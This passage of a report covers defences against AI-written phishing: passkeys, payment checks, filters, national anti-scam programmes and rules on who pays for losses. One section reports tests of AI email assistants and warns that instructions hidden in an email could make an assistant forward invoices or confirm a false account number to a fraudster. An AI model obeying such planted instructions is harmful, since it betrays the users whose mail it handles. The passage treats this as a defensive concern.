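Ho and colleagues suggest that employers may get more for their money from technical protection, such as hardware login keys and password managers. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* (2026) likewise advises that the core defences against email phishing still apply when AI writes the message. A passkey is a login credential that can be stored on an ordinary phone or computer and uses the same principle as a hardware key:

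1. When the clerk in Tampere sets up a passkey for Microsoft 365, the clerk's device creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, gives Microsoft the public key, and records which domain the pair belongs to.
2. At each login, Microsoft's page sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser checks the domain of the page that sent the challenge, and the device looks for a passkey that belongs to that domain.
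4. If there is one, the clerk unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key.
5. Microsoft uses the public key to check the signature and lets the clerk in.

A passkey won't work on the fraudster's copy of the login page because the page has a different domain. Even if the email and the page convince the clerk, there is no password to type. The fraudster could pass on a genuine challenge from Microsoft, but the browser would still detect the false domain. This check doesn't involve the text of the email, so the protection is the same in Finnish, English and isiZulu.

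A one-time code sent by text message gives limited protection, because an employee can type it into a fake page and the fraudster can use it within seconds. A password manager checks the domain before it fills in a password, but a determined user can still copy the password into the fake page.

Fraudsters can get around a passkey if the account also accepts a password and a code. They can use a fake page to tell the victim that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password and code instead. Device code phishing also gets around a passkey, because the victim signs in on Microsoft's genuine page. An employer can reduce these risks by switching off login methods its staff don't need.

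A passkey does not stop a fraudster from persuading someone to pay. In the Tampere case, it would have kept the fraudster out of the clerk's mailbox, and so away from the genuine invoices. But the fraudster could still have sent a less accurate invoice from the lookalike domain, or a perfect one from the supplier's own hijacked account. A secure bank login would not have stopped the company from then sending the money to the wrong account.

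### Checks before a payment

The most direct protection against a false invoice is a phone call. When a message gives a new account number for a supplier, the clerk calls the supplier on a phone number the company already had. A fraudster who controls the email conversation usually doesn't control that phone line. Calling a number given in the message is useless, because the fraudster may answer, perhaps with a cloned voice.

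Calling a supplier to confirm a change of bank details costs little compared with the possible loss. In an invented example, a company's suppliers change their details 100 times a year, and each call takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour. The calls would cost about $670 a year. Based on FBI figures, the average loss per complaint of business email compromise is about $123,000, so the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss in 180 years.

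The check fails if the fraudster has already changed the phone number in the company's records, or if staff skip the call when they are in a hurry. A message supposedly from the chief executive can create that hurry, so the rule has to apply to the chief executive's requests too. A clerk who reads a foreign supplier's emails with a translation tool may also be reluctant to phone, so the company could agree in advance on a contact who speaks a shared language.

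Requiring a second person to approve payments helps if that person checks something the first person didn't. If two people each miss 30% of false invoices, and their mistakes are independent, 9% will get past both of them. If the second person only looks at the same convincing email, that share could stay close to 30%. The second approver should compare the account number with earlier payments or confirm that someone has made the call.

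Limited access rights reduce what a fraudster can do with one stolen account. The employee who enters invoices should not also be able to change a supplier's bank details and release the payment. A clerk who needs only this year's invoices should not have access to ten years of correspondence. These limits work whatever language the phishing message is written in, but a company with one bookkeeper has nobody to share the tasks with.

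No trial described here measured how many false payments these checks prevent, so the case for them rests on how the fraud works. An employer could test the checks by sending its accounts staff simulated requests to change bank details and counting how many reach final approval, while blocking any actual payment.

### Reporting a suspicious email

One alert employee can protect the others by reporting a message. In the 15-month trial, employees could report messages with a button in their email program. About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees of a company, 8 to 25 would report it.

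The company could handle the reports. More than 21,000 employees had the reporting button, but software sorted their reports first, leaving the IT department only about 1.5 emails a day to examine.

Reports can still come too late. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated emails that recipients had both clicked and reported, and only nine were reported before the first click. A fast security team can therefore protect later readers but often not the first victim. Reporting helps even less against spear phishing, because the email may go to only one employee.

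Reporting a phishing email helps even after an employee has fallen for it, because the employer can block the stolen login before the fraudster finds an invoice to exploit. In the 15-month trial, only 6% of the untrained employees who took a dangerous step reported the email immediately. Employers who punish people for clicking give them a reason to stay silent. Reports also provide examples of phishing in the local language, which a filter for Finnish or isiZulu needs.

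### AI assistants that read the email

An AI assistant can summarise a person's email, draft replies and sometimes follow links without asking. In principle, it could protect the recipient better than a general filter, because it may have access to earlier correspondence and a supplier's usual account number. How well it protects them can depend as much on its instructions as on the choice of model.

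In Litvak's test, the models had to follow or block the links in 2,000 model-written emails, half of which contained real phishing links. These are the averages across all 11 models for five of the ten sets of instructions:

| Instructions to the assistant | Phishing let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
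| Be helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Do the task, with no further guidance | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with its safest instructions, but 97% when told to avoid delays. An employer who wants a fast assistant may give it instructions like the latter without considering how they affect security.

More specific instructions helped at first. When Litvak told GPT-4o mini to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's domain, it caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate emails. But the domains matched in 98.4% of the test's legitimate emails, which is unrealistic for many inboxes. The model blocked 72 of 100 additional legitimate emails that linked to another domain, such as to a shared document.

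Fraudsters can also make the domains match. In 73 of the phishing emails, the sender's address and the link used the same domain, and GPT-4o mini caught only 30% of these. The Tampere email would belong to this group, because its sender's address and link both use the lookalike domain. The models' explanations for letting such emails through nearly always cited the matching domains as a sign of legitimacy.

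Litvak suggests giving assistants outside information, such as the age of a domain. An assistant could also compare the account number on an invoice with the company's payment records. Neither check depends on the language of the email.

The experiment did not compare languages. In the filter test by Hasan and colleagues, the models raised more false alarms outside English. An assistant that did the same would block more legitimate invoices, and its users might tell it to be less cautious.

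Instructions hidden in an email have already fooled some filters. They are more dangerous when the email is read by an AI assistant that can send messages, because it might forward old invoices to the fraudster or confirm a false account number in a reply. The hidden text can be in any language the model understands, so an assistant that handles Finnish email also has to resist instructions in English. Employers can limit the damage by letting the assistant read email and draft replies but requiring a person to approve every message and payment.

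### People who have to protect themselves

Many of these protections depend on having an employer. A self-employed translator has no second approver, and a pensioner has no security team to report to. Both can call their bank on the number printed on their card, but they will do so only if they suspect something or have made it a habit.

Passkeys are free but need a reasonably modern device and a way to recover the account if that device is lost. They don't suit people who share a phone with relatives or use a library computer. The refugees in the study by Menon and colleagues were generally uncomfortable with computers, so a new login method might lock some of them out of their accounts. Scam detection on phones also depends on the model, country and language, as Google's features show.

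Employees are not equally protected either. In the 15-month trial, shop staff and others who mainly used one specialised program fell for more of the simulated emails than office workers did, and reported fewer of them (7.6%, compared with 22%). Employees aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click. An employer that disciplines everyone who clicks will mainly penalise junior and lower-paid staff.

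In San Diego, 56% of the hospital employees clicked on at least one phishing message in eight months, although most were receiving training. When most people eventually click, it is hard to call a click careless. A rule that holds people responsible for recognising every fraudulent message would demand more of a pensioner at home than trained hospital staff could manage.

The main argument for giving recipients some responsibility is that only they can take certain precautions, such as calling a supplier before changing an account number, and they may stop taking them if they never bear a loss. This argument supports a duty to take specific precautions, but not a duty to detect lies. A company with an accounts department can fairly be expected to call the supplier every time. Private individuals can follow simpler rules, such as never moving money because of an incoming call, if someone has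 explained the rules in a language they understand. A bank that tells customers to call back on a known number should also be able to answer in the languages its customers speak.

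## How much protection the layers give together

AI companies, email services, employers and banks each stop some phishing, but none of them stops all of it. A layered defence puts several safeguards in sequence, so that a message must get past all of them to do harm. A shorter version of the earlier expected-loss formula, counting victims instead of money, gives a first estimate of what they achieve together:

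expected victims = messages attempted × share that passes the filter × click rate × share of clicks that lead to a loss

The click rate here is the share of delivered messages that lead to a click. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters try to send 100,000 messages, the filter lets 20% through, 10% of those get a click, and 5% of the clicks lead to a loss. That makes 20,000 delivered messages, 2,000 clicks and 100 victims.

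Halving any one of the four factors halves the number of victims to 50, whether an AI company prevents half of the messages or a bank stops half of the thefts. The choice between layers therefore depends on how far each can reduce its factor, what that costs, and how easily fraudsters can get round it.

Training like that in San Diego, which lowered an average click rate of 13.8% by 1.7 percentage points, would reduce the 100 victims to about 88. A filter that improved from catching 80% of phishing to catching 90% would reduce them to 50. The harm is proportional to the share a layer misses, so an improvement from 98% to 99% also halves it.

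Each layer also reduces the number of people the other layers can save. In the example, halving the first factor saves 50 people, halving a second saves 25, and halving a third saves 12 or 13. If all three improvements cost the same, the third costs four times as much per person saved as the first.

The formula's result is only as accurate as the rates used in it. Braun and colleagues found that dangerous reactions to phishing vary so much between organisations that results from a single employer don't apply to other industries. The factors can also affect one another. Suppose 90,000 of the messages are crude and would get clicks from 1% of recipients, and 10,000 are well made and would get clicks from 10%. A filter that removes every crude message blocks 90% of the messages but prevents only 47% of the clicks.

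Fraudsters can respond to a better filter by writing better emails. In the study by Rozema and Davis, the click rate rose from 7.0% to 15.0% as the simulated emails became harder to recognise. An increase of that size would cancel out the benefit of a better filter that let through half as many messages.

### When fraudsters go round a layer

Suppose a model refuses a share r of fraudulent requests. Attempts fall by r only if every refused fraudster gives up. If a share s of them switch to another model and send the same messages, the effect is smaller:

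reduction in attempts = r × (1 − s)

If the model refuses 80% of fraudulent requests and 90% of the refused fraudsters switch to another model, it refuses to write 80,000 of the 100,000 messages, but fraudsters write 72,000 of those with the other model. Only 8,000 messages are never written, so the number of victims falls from 100 to 92. Even if the model refused every fraudulent request, there would still be 90 victims. If only 45% of refused fraudsters switched, an 80% refusal rate would reduce the number of victims to 56.

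For a fraudster who can run open-weight models, s is probably close to 1, since Czybik and colleagues used such models to write tailored emails for about $0.03 each. For a beginner, it may be much lower.

A fraudster who switches may have to accept a worse model. If its messages lead to only a fraction q as many victims as the first model's would have, the formula becomes:

reduction in victims = r × (1 − s × q)

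With q at 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, refusals prevent 22% of the harm instead of 8%. In a language that the alternative models write badly, q might be 0.3, and refusals would then prevent 58%. But if the first model refused only 40% of requests in that language, the figure would drop to 29%.

Fraudsters can switch methods as well as AI companies. If their text messages are blocked, they can use adverts, and they can send false invoices instead of stealing logins. Any measure of what a layer achieves has to count the frauds that replaced the ones it stopped.

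### Two moderate weaknesses in one language

The next example compares 100,000 messages in English with 100,000 in a local language. The click rates are rounded from the results for the church email in the Melanesian trial, where the University of Auckland reported over 30% in the local language and less than half that in English. The other rates are assumptions.

| Step | English | Local language |
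|---|---|---|
| Messages attempted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Delivered (assumed: 5% and 15% pass the filter) | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Clicks (15% and 30% of delivered messages) | 750 | 4,500 |
| Victims (assumed: 2% of clicks in both languages) | 15 | 90 |

When a filter stops 85% of phishing and the click rate is twice as high as in English, there are six times as many victims as in English, though either figure might look acceptable on its own. Bringing the local-language filter up to the English standard would reduce the 90 victims to 30, and the higher click rate would account for all of the remaining gap.

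The sixfold gap is not a forecast, because the local language did not raise click rates for every kind of email in the trial. With equal click rates, the assumed filter rates would still produce a threefold gap. Spero and colleagues say only that low-resource languages are "likely to have less effective mail filters". Russello and Spero, in their article for the University of Auckland, attribute this to the small datasets that developers have for many Pacific languages. They don't report how much phishing gets through.

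### Layers that fail for the same reason

Multiplying average rates assumes that a message that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This assumption fails when a language has little training text, because the shortage can weaken a model's refusals, an email filter and an AI assistant in that language. Awareness training can have a similar gap. Russello told PMN News that security tools work less well in languages like Sāmoan, and that generic, English-only awareness programmes miss the cultural details fraudsters exploit.

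Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,000 phishing emails are in English and 1,000 are in a low-resource language. An email service and an AI assistant each check the text, and each misses 4% of the English emails and 64% of the others, or 10% overall. Multiplying the two averages suggests that 1% of the emails, or 100, would get past both checks.

In fact about 424 would get through, 410 of them in the low-resource language. Replacing the second text check with a bank check that misses 10% of frauds in every language gives a very different result:

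| Second layer | English frauds that succeed | Low-resource-language frauds that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another text check with the same weakness | 14 | 410 | 424 |
| A bank check that works equally well in all languages | 36 | 64 | 100 |

For simplicity, the table treats every email that gets past both layers as a successful fraud. The two possible second layers have the same average miss rate, but the bank check leaves less than a quarter as many victims because its miss rate doesn't depend on the language. English speakers would be slightly better off with the second text check, so a company that tests only in English would choose the wrong one.

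Even the figure of 410 may be too low, because it depends on the two text checks making unrelated mistakes within the low-resource language. If both checks learned from the same small collection of emails, they could miss the same phishing emails, and up to 640 would get through.

### Singapore's programme

Singapore has safeguards at most of the steps between the message and the payment. Government agencies send their text messages under a single name, gov.sg. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), agencies have sent 360 million messages this way, and no scam message has carried the name. In the first half of 2026, telecoms companies blocked more than 11 million suspected scam texts and 70 million calls, and the police disrupted over 52,200 scam websites, 72% more than a year earlier.

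Since October 2025, major retail banks have also blocked or held transfers that would drain large sums from accounts with significant balances. Customers can lock part of their savings against online transfers, and about 589,000 have done so. If a victim still believes the fraudster after the police intervene, the police can order banks to restrict the victim's accounts. The police issued 18 such orders in the first year.

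Scam losses in Singapore have fallen steadily. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that they fell 17.9% in 2025, from S$1,112.4 million to S$913.1 million. In the first half of 2026 they were S$410.6 million, again 17.9% lower than in the same months of 2025.

Phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026, while the number of cases fell only from 3,772 to 3,104. Most of the improvement therefore came from a drop in the average loss per case, from about S$8,000 to S$3,100. That drop is consistent with banks stopping large transfers, but the police don't report how much of the change the banks' measures caused.

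Losses from business email compromise, by contrast, rose from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, an increase nearly twice as large as the fall in phishing losses. Paying a false invoice like the one in the Tampere example may look like routine business to a bank. There were only 262 cases, so a few very large ones could account for much of the rise.

Fraudsters do not seem to have replaced all the contacts they lost. Cases that began with a phone call fell by about 1,600, and cases on messaging services and social media also fell. Those that began on shopping platforms rose by only 33. Some fraudsters may have given up or started calling people in other countries, whose cases would not appear in Singapore's figures.

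Other things changed besides the layers. Courts could sentence scammers to caning from 30 December 2025, and the police investigated more than 2,900 suspects in the first half of 2026. The government also limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards and issued directives to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation scams. Because all of this happened at once and there was no comparison group, the figures can't show which measure worked. Singpass passkeys can't explain the figures, though, because the national login service only introduced them on 1 July 2026, after the period ended.

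One trial in Singapore gives a more direct measure of what two parties gain by working together. The police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for every account on it the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. The police haven't said how much money this saved.

### The United Kingdom's programme

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) collects the addresses of malicious websites and passes them to internet providers through a service called Share and Defend. When a customer clicks a link to a listed site, the provider's system for looking up web addresses blocks the connection. The service began in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's Cyber Service for Telcos Blocks One Billion Malicious Site Attempts*. Protection may vary between providers because each can choose which sites to block (Computer Weekly, 2026).

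The NCSC also has sites taken down. Its contractor, Netcraft, says in *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) that it carried out 1.2 million takedowns in the past year and removed over half of phishing addresses within an hour. Not every blocked click or takedown prevents a loss, because many of the people involved would have lost nothing anyway and fraudsters can put up new sites. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) gives the UK's share of global phishing as 2%, down from over 5% in 2016. The share could have fallen because of the takedowns, because phishing grew faster elsewhere, or because fraudsters moved abroad.

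Banks have added their own checks. One of these, confirmation of payee, compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. It should work well against false invoices, because the fraudster's account is unlikely to be in the supplier's name. It does little against a fake investment company with an account in its own name.

The losses fit this pattern. UK Finance, the banking industry's association, divides authorised payment fraud into two groups in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). In the first, the victim means to pay a genuine person or company, but the money goes to a fraudster. These losses fell to about £139 million in 2025. They included £41.3 million from false invoices and similar requests, the lowest figure for that type since 2020. In the second group, which includes fake investments and romances, the victim pays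 the intended recipient, who turns out to be a fraudster. These losses rose by 35% to £437 million.

Total losses from authorised payment fraud therefore rose by 19%, to £576.4 million. Based on the published growth rates, losses in the first group fell by about £21 million, while losses in the second rose by about £113 million. Some fraudsters may have moved from the first group to the second, but even if that accounted for the whole £21 million fall, it would explain less than a fifth of the second group's rise. Investment and romance scams can also take years to be discovered, so part of the 2025 total comes from frauds that began before some of the newer safeguards.

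In its foreword to the report, the fraud detection company BioCatch says that phishing attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose by 140% in 2025. If attempts rose similarly at other banks, a layer could have stopped a larger share of phishing without reducing the amount lost. But BioCatch sells protection against these attempts and doesn't explain how it counted them.

Card fraud shows why it matters whether one counts victims or money. One-time codes and other checks have made each theft smaller, but criminals now trick people into handing over the codes. The amount stolen in 2025 was 11% lower than in 2018, the peak year for card fraud losses, but the number of cases was 44% higher. That is a failure under the formula at the start of this section, though a bank looking at its losses would call it a success.

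### Fewer scam texts in Australia, but higher losses

An Australian industry code requires telecoms companies to block scam calls and texts, and in 2025 they reported blocking 492.7 million calls and 153.5 million texts. Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, received 73.5% fewer reports of scam texts in 2025 than in 2023, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026).

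Yet total reported scam losses rose 7.8% in 2025, to A$2.18 billion. Phishing losses rose 15.5% and losses from redirected payments rose 9.3%. MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting* says losses from scams that began online rose 21%, which suggests that fraudsters moved from texts to websites and social media.

Another possible explanation is that the blocked texts were mostly ones that people recognised and reported without losing anything, like the crude messages in the earlier example. Reports of scam texts to Scamwatch fell by 48,307 between 2024 and 2025, which accounted for almost all of the 48,773 fall in its total reports. But reports that included a loss rose from 22,408 to 28,202. If so, blocking these texts spares people a nuisance but prevents fewer losses than the number of blocked messages suggests.

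The longer trend is better. *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, from the ACCC, the competition regulator that runs the National Anti-Scam Centre, puts losses 29.7% below their peak. The centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026) shows that losses reported to Scamwatch were 17% lower in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier.

Australia's register of sender names for text messages explains none of these results. It was not due to become mandatory until 1 July 2026, and the pilot had only 71 registered names at the end of 2025. Other measures overlapped with the period, including website takedowns, account locks and the gradual introduction of confirmation of payee.

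The National Anti-Scam Centre estimates that its website takedowns prevented A$89.4 million in losses, or about A$12,000 for each site removed. It based this estimate on the average loss per reported site. That assumes each site would have taken as much again, and that the fraudsters did not replace it.

### A bank and a university

Figures from a single organisation can show more clearly how its layers combine. At the Finnish bank OP Pohjola, about 30 of every 100 scams reach a payment attempt and 16 succeed. Nearly all authorised payment frauds, in which nobody breaks into the online bank, would reach a payment attempt. If the bank stopped the same share of those attempts, about 53 of every 100 such frauds would succeed. The bank hasn't published a before-and-after comparison, so these figures describe its current system but don't measure how much each addition reduced losses.

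The university in Braunschweig combined a commercial spam filter with regular phishing exercises. In two exercises in 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on fake password emails. In a later experiment by Czybik and colleagues, 4.1% of recipients clicked on a similar email, about a third lower than the average of the two earlier rates. The researchers suggest that staff had become more aware of phishing.

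Holidays and inactive accounts may also have contributed to the improvement, and the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The improvement did not carry over to the tailored emails. The experiment measured only clicks, and the test emails bypassed the filter.

Czybik and colleagues recommend adding layers that work after a click: multi-factor authentication (proof of identity besides the password), limited access rights, and networks divided so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. The experiment did not test these measures. They would reduce the last factor in the formula. A better-written email changes that factor only if it also persuades someone to make a payment.

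### Whether each party relies on the others

Having several layers of protection can make each party less careful. Some of the government employees in Melanesia clicked because they expected the email system to have removed anything dangerous. Suppose a new filter halves the number of phishing emails that arrive, but recipients relax and their click rate rises from 10% to 15%. The number of victims falls by only a quarter, and it would not fall at all if the click rate doubled to 20%.

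When a bank gets better at stopping fraudulent payments, each phishing email that a filter catches prevents less harm, so a company that weighs costs against benefits will spend less on its filter. It has even less reason to spend if somebody else pays for the losses. UK Finance complains of an "asymmetry of liability" because banks are the only sector that has to reimburse victims, although 66% of authorised payment fraud begins online and another 17% through telecoms. The association represents banks and wants other industries to contribute, but companies that don't have to reimburse victims do have less incentive to prevent fraud.

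A measured duty can counter this by requiring each party to meet a standard for its own layer, whatever the others do, and having somebody check the result. In 2025, for instance, Australia's communications regulator penalised three telecoms companies a total of over A$4 million for breaking rules against mobile number fraud. Singapore publishes the number of scam cases on individual platforms. Its police report that cases on the marketplace Carousell rose by 17.1% in the first half of 2026 while those on every other designated platform fell, so the national improvement doesn't hide Carousell's increase.

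The UK offers a partial test of whether protection makes customers careless. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised payment fraud. In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules, and firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The low rejection rate doesn't show that customers were careful, since firms may find carelessness hard to prove.

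The pattern of losses is more informative. If refunds had made people generally careless, losses from false invoices and impersonation should have risen too, but they fell. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp increases in fraudulent transfers within the same bank and to other countries. The mandatory scheme covers neither, so customers had more reason to be careful with these payments, and carelessness encouraged by refunds is an unlikely cause. Fraudsters may instead have moved to payments that banks had less incentive to check.

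The choice of measure matters as much as the duty. The number of blocked texts goes up when a telecoms company improves its filter, but also when fraudsters send more texts. A regulator could instead send harmless test messages through each layer and record the share that the layer misses, along with the share of legitimate messages it blocks. It would have to test each language separately, because in the example with two text checks, a service that missed 64% of phishing in the low-resource language could truthfully report that it caught 90% overall.

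## Who should bear the duty and the loss

When a phishing fraud succeeds, the law has to determine who should have prevented it and who should pay for it, and these may be different parties. For example, a bank can refund a pensioner within days, then try to recover the money from a messaging service that could have stopped the fraud more cheaply.

### Five principles

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the cheapest cost avoider liable, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A party that has to pay for losses has reason to take a precaution if:

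cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of a loss × size of the loss

Phoning suppliers about changed bank details easily meets this condition for a company like the one in Tampere. A bank's automatic check of the account name may be cheaper still, but the company is better placed to ask the supplier whether the change is genuine.

Responsibility could also go to the party that controls the harmful step, knows most about the context, profits from the activity, or can best spread the loss over many people. These principles often favour different parties:

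| Principle | AI company | Email service or platform | Bank | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Accounts with several warning signs; nothing for models that others run | Known malicious links, fraudulent adverts | Mismatched names, unusual transfers | A phone call, if the recipient is a company with a known supplier |
| Control over the harmful step | Writing | Delivery | Transfer of the money | Approval of the payment |
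| Knowledge of context | The customer's requests | Sender, link, similar messages | Payment history, receiving account | Past dealings with the supposed sender |
| Profit from the activity | A few cents per message | Advertising revenue in some frauds | Little on an ordinary transfer | None |
| Ability to spread the loss | High for a large company | High for a large company | High | Low without insurance |

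It is unclear how much AI companies would owe under the profit principle. At about $0.04 per email, 10,000 phishing emails would bring them about $400. Giving up that revenue would barely help the victims. But if everyone who earned anything from a fraud owed the whole loss, the fraudster's phone company would owe it too.

The principle is most convincing when applied to advertising platforms, because they can earn more by not checking ads closely. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports the banking association's complaint that tech firms profit from fraud.

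Fraud can take years of savings from a single victim, but the same loss can be almost unnoticeable when spread across many people. People and businesses in the UK lost £316 million to authorised payment fraud in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That is about £6 for each of the country's roughly 55 million adults. But spreading losses helps prevent further fraud only if the party that pays can also act to prevent it.

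The principles conflict over the false invoice in Tampere. The company that received it knows the context and can prevent the fraud at lower cost, but the bank is better able to spread the loss. The principles conflict less when a pensioner gets a text message in the bank's name. The pensioner has no easy way to recognise the fraud, whereas the bank can delay the transfer, check the receiving account and absorb the loss.

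A sensible division would give each party the duties it can perform cheaply and make it pay for losses that result from its failure to perform them. Banks would refund private individuals for most of the remaining losses and spread the cost across all their customers. A company with an accounts department, by contrast, can check its own payments and buy insurance.

### What an AI company owes

Narayanan and Kapoor think a model usually lacks the context to recognise phishing. They still argue in AI Snake Oil that developers morally ought to bear some of the burden that misuse places on society, because developers also keep the profits from beneficial use. This burden goes beyond stolen money. For example, everyone now has to learn that a realistic video may be fake.

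They see no legal tool that would make developers pay, and they call liability very messy. As a first step, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They link this to the least cost avoider principle, since misuse is easier to recognise from an account's history than from a single request.

Heiding and Lermen go further, suggesting that governments consider requiring AI companies to monitor and disrupt threats, with possible civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safety measures. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to invest in safety and give victims a way to claim compensation. They also suggest identity checks for people who buy domain names, which would have made the lookalike domain in the Tampere example riskier to buy.

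The case for mandatory monitoring is stronger than the case for civil liability. AI companies that host their models already have most of the necessary data, and a regulator could test their monitoring with imitation scams. In a civil case, a court would have to decide whether the victim would have lost the money even if the company had banned the fraudster's account in time, since the fraudster might have switched to an open-weight model.

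### Four ways to divide a loss

The UK, the EU, Singapore and Australia have each chosen a different combination of duties and refunds:

| | UK | EU | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Mandatory reimbursement rules | Payment Services Regulation | Shared Responsibility Framework | Scams Prevention Framework |
| Status | In force since October 2024 | Parliament's final vote due on 14 December 2026 | In effect since December 2024 | Act passed in February 2025; duties begin once the minister designates a sector |
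| Main fraud covered | Bank transfers that the victim was tricked into making | The same, if the fraudster posed as the victim's own bank | Phishing that captures login details, which the fraudster uses to take money | Most kinds of scam |
| Who pays | The victim's bank, which recovers half from the receiving bank | The victim's bank, which can sometimes recover the money from a hosting company | The bank if it breached a duty; if not, the telecoms company if it did; otherwise the victim | Companies that breached their duties; otherwise the victim |
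| Limit | £85,000 | None | None | No automatic refund; the complaints scheme sets limits |
| Main exceptions | Gross negligence, card and foreign payments, late claims | Gross negligence, business customers | Payments the victim made personally, malware | Losses without a breach of duty |
| Platforms | Do not pay | Pay banks if they knew of the fraudulent content and left it up | Do not pay | Covered once designated |

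#### The United Kingdom

*APP scam reimbursement* (Yurday, 2026) explains that the British reimbursement rules protect consumers, very small businesses and small charities that make a transfer to another UK account. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, though it can pause the deadline to gather information and take up to 35. It can deduct up to £100, but not from customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

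A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but it has to prove the negligence. This exception does not apply to vulnerable customers. Anyone who loses more than £85,000 can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Ombudsman can award up to £455,000, but only if it decides the bank acted unfairly.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) says the £85,000 reimbursement limit covers 99.8% of cases. The share of money it covers must be smaller, because the few cases above the limit are the largest. Banks and payment firms refunded £173 million in the scheme's first year, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

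The British scheme doesn't require online platforms to contribute. In 2024 the press reported a government plan to make them reimburse victims, but Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) reported no progress on it by December 2025. An independent review found that some victims still get nothing because of the scheme's limits and exceptions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). After the review, the regulator planned to open a consultation on the scheme in December 2026.

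#### The European Union

The EU's regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably from late 2028.

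The refund for impersonation is narrow. Under Article 59 of the agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), a bank has to refund a consumer in full if the fraudster posed as that bank through channels attributed to it, such as its phone number or email address. The consumer must promptly tell the bank and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it has to prove any claim that the consumer was grossly negligent.

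The April 2024 text of Article 59, given in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), would have helped many more people because it also covered fraud by people posing as any other relevant public or private entity. The negotiators dropped those words, so someone who pays a fake builder, police officer or relative has no claim under Article 59.

Two other articles protect payers more broadly. Article 57 entitles the payer to a refund if a bank fails to check the payee's name as required and the payment goes wrong as a result. Article 83 requires the payer's bank to refund a payment if it cannot show that both banks monitored the payment for fraud. The wording doesn't exclude companies, but these articles would rarely help the one in Tampere, because a bank can run the required checks and still miss a false invoice.

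The regulation also extends duties beyond banks. Email and messaging services must take measures against impersonation fraud, including faked email addresses. Very large online platforms must ask advertisers of financial services for proof of authorisation. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, platforms will be liable to banks that refunded customers if somebody told the platform about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it. A platform that nobody told owes the bank nothing under this rule, and the regulation does not require it to search for such content.

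EU authorities can act against platforms without waiting for the regulation. In December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts (PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections*, 2026). But such action does not refund victims. In Ireland, authorised payment fraud makes up more than 45% of payment fraud by value, with losses of €74.8 million, and the central bank says firms must do more to stop victims being left out of pocket (The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*).

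#### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's framework is a set of guidelines on phishing in which the victim enters login details on a fake page and the fraudster then takes the money. Banks must delay risky activity for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, send real-time alerts and provide a way to block an account at any hour. Telecoms companies must block text messages that contain known malicious links or come from unauthorised senders.

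Under the framework, a bank that breached any of its duties bears the full loss. If the bank complied but the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss. The bank's liability is considered first because it looks after the customer's money. The framework does not cover payments that victims make themselves on a false invoice, and it does not require messaging apps or AI companies to contribute.

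Australia's Act gives a wider range of companies duties to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government chose to start with banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media and direct messaging. Serious breaches can bring fines of more than A$50 million. A victim can seek compensation from several companies through one external complaints scheme, but only for losses connected with a breach.

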